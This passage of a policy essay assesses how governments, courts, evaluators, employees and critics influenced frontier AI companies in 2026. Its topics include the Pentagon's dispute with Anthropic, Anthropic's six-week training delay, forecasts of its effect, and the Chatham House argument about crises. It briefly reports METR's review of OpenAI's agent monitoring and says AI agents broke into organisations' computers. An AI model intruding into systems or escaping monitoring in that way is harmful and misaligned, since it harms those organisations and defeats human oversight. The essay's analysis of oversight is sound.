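The White House's voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 covers outside audits, internal controls and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

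Britain's plan is at an even earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants international principles before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so the plan does not yet require anything of companies.

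### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

States can also press companies to remove limits. Anthropic sought assurances from the American defence department that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect the armed forces from unreliable suppliers.

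The courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

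Anthropic challenged the designation in court, so the Pentagon had not yet obtained the change it wanted. But the argument the judges accepted could matter beyond this case, because if armed forces insist on models that their makers cannot alter, any later safeguards will depend on the armed forces.

### Evaluators and employees

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the review began. OpenAI later announced that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

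Employees have applied pressure too. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow everyone down together.

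They were asking for the option of a slowdown, not a slowdown itself. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small part of what that option would require, and the statement may have had no influence on the agreement.

Employees can also influence a company by deciding where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei gives no examples and has an interest in the story being true.

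### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Like Dafoe, it pointed to competition, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

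Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its principles when they became expensive. On 18 November 2026, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company." The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

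Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

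Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. In the median result, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime and the company could start its training run in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low.

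Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. The same forecasters expect this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, because the wait recurs with every model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

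In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to require, by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would gain far less time than that. Their estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same model.

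The disagreement behind these numbers is about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part of this without arguing for it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to easing off the accelerator slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

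The estimate of two or three days is a strong objection to the delay as a way of slowing AI down, but a weaker one to the delay as safety work. If six weeks of better security stop somebody from stealing the weights, an estimate of arrival dates won't measure that benefit. Outsiders may get some evidence about how Anthropic uses the time, because in September it gave independent evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

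The delay also shows what Anthropic gave up in February. It can still pause training, but it now decides for itself when to pause and for how long. Under a published commitment, employees or regulators could have pointed to a condition for pausing and asked why the company was still training. The critics may have influenced the November decision, but the evidence is weak. Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, and training had been due to start in the same month as the critics' statement, so the decision may well have come before it.

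### Would a crisis make coordination possible?

Voluntary steps by one company leave its competitors free to continue, which is why both Lifland and the employees want governments to act together. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the British policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that this may become possible only after a crisis. They list four obstacles. First, the United States and China each put national advantage first, and China cannot accept outside inspection of its models. Second, international bodies lack the power to enforce rules. Third, companies have far more money and expertise than regulators. Britain's AI institute started with 100 million pounds for two years, which they estimate is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Fourth, governments disagree about basic facts.

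A crisis could help with several of these obstacles at once, because it forces quick decisions and makes blocking them politically damaging. Wilkinson and colleagues expect this opportunity to be short. They recommend preparing draft treaties, agreed limits, emergency powers for public safety institutes, ways of shutting down models, and private channels between governments. Their examples suggest that a response works best when it can use existing institutions.

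The agreements that followed Chernobyl suggest that crises make safeguards easier to win but do much less to change a technology's direction. Five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards, but left every country free to build whatever reactor it liked. Governments also added safeguards after the banking crisis of 2007–08, when they created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter rules for banks.

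The paper examines three crises in detail, including the pandemic, which it treats partly as a warning. It does not count the crises that led to nothing, so it cannot show how often a crisis produces useful rules.

The months since the paper appeared are a modest test of its argument. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, and governments responded with questions to companies, a voluntary accord and a hotline, but no binding agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that these incidents were too small to count as a crisis. That may be true, but unless somebody specifies in advance how large a crisis has to be, the same reply could explain any failure to coordinate. The hotline also suggests that rivals can make small agreements without a catastrophe, which the paper allows for in narrow areas.

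A crisis might instead make rivalry worse. The legal scholar Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that states define "risk" and "security" loosely and use both to gain an advantage over one another. Their rules make it harder for countries to learn from each other's experience, which adds a political version of the Collingridge dilemma to the technical one. Shen concentrates on the United States and the EU, but the argument applies equally to China. The American order of June 2026 fits Shen's argument well, because officials were apparently worried about a weakness in a model's safeguards but issued a rule about the nationality of its users.

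The Chatham House paper's advice is therefore better supported than its prediction. Draft agreements and tested ways of shutting down a model would be useful even if no single crisis unites governments. Relying on a crisis would be much riskier, since the first serious one might be an irreversible loss of control.

### Has anyone outside changed direction?

The table sets out how each change came about. The last column is a judgement from the timing and from what each company wanted.

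| Actor and change | Time taken | Kind | Did it last? | Would the company have done it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers: GPT-4o restored | 5 days | Veto of its removal | Six months | No |
| The Raine family: parental controls in ChatGPT | 34 days | Safeguard | Yes, and OpenAI added age prediction | Probably, but later |
| Families and regulators: no open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | 13 months | Veto for one group of users | No reversal by early 2026 | Unlikely |
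| American government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off | Under 7 hours | Veto | 19 days | No |
| American government: new classifier | 19 days | Safeguard | The models returned with it | Possibly |
| METR: wider monitoring of training | In place by the time METR published | Safeguard | In force in October 2026 | Possibly |
| Anthropic's critics: six-week training delay | 12 days after their statement | Temporary veto by the company on itself | Until January at the earliest | Probably |

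None of these changes altered how companies build frontier models, whether the models reason in writing, or how far AI takes over AI research. The subscribers came closest to changing the direction of design, because they persuaded OpenAI to offer a warmer manner and let people adjust it. This changed the character of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but OpenAI could do it without giving up anything it wanted.

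One likely reason is that users, families and governments mostly respond to models that are already on sale or have already caused harm, after the company has made its main design choices in private. METR's review is an exception because it covered the training process, but only because OpenAI gave the reviewers access.

The record could also be missing cases. A company may drop a design because it expects employees or regulators to object, and then nobody outside hears about it. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the researchers' July 2025 warning is one reason OpenAI did not give Astra many more unwritten steps than its older models.
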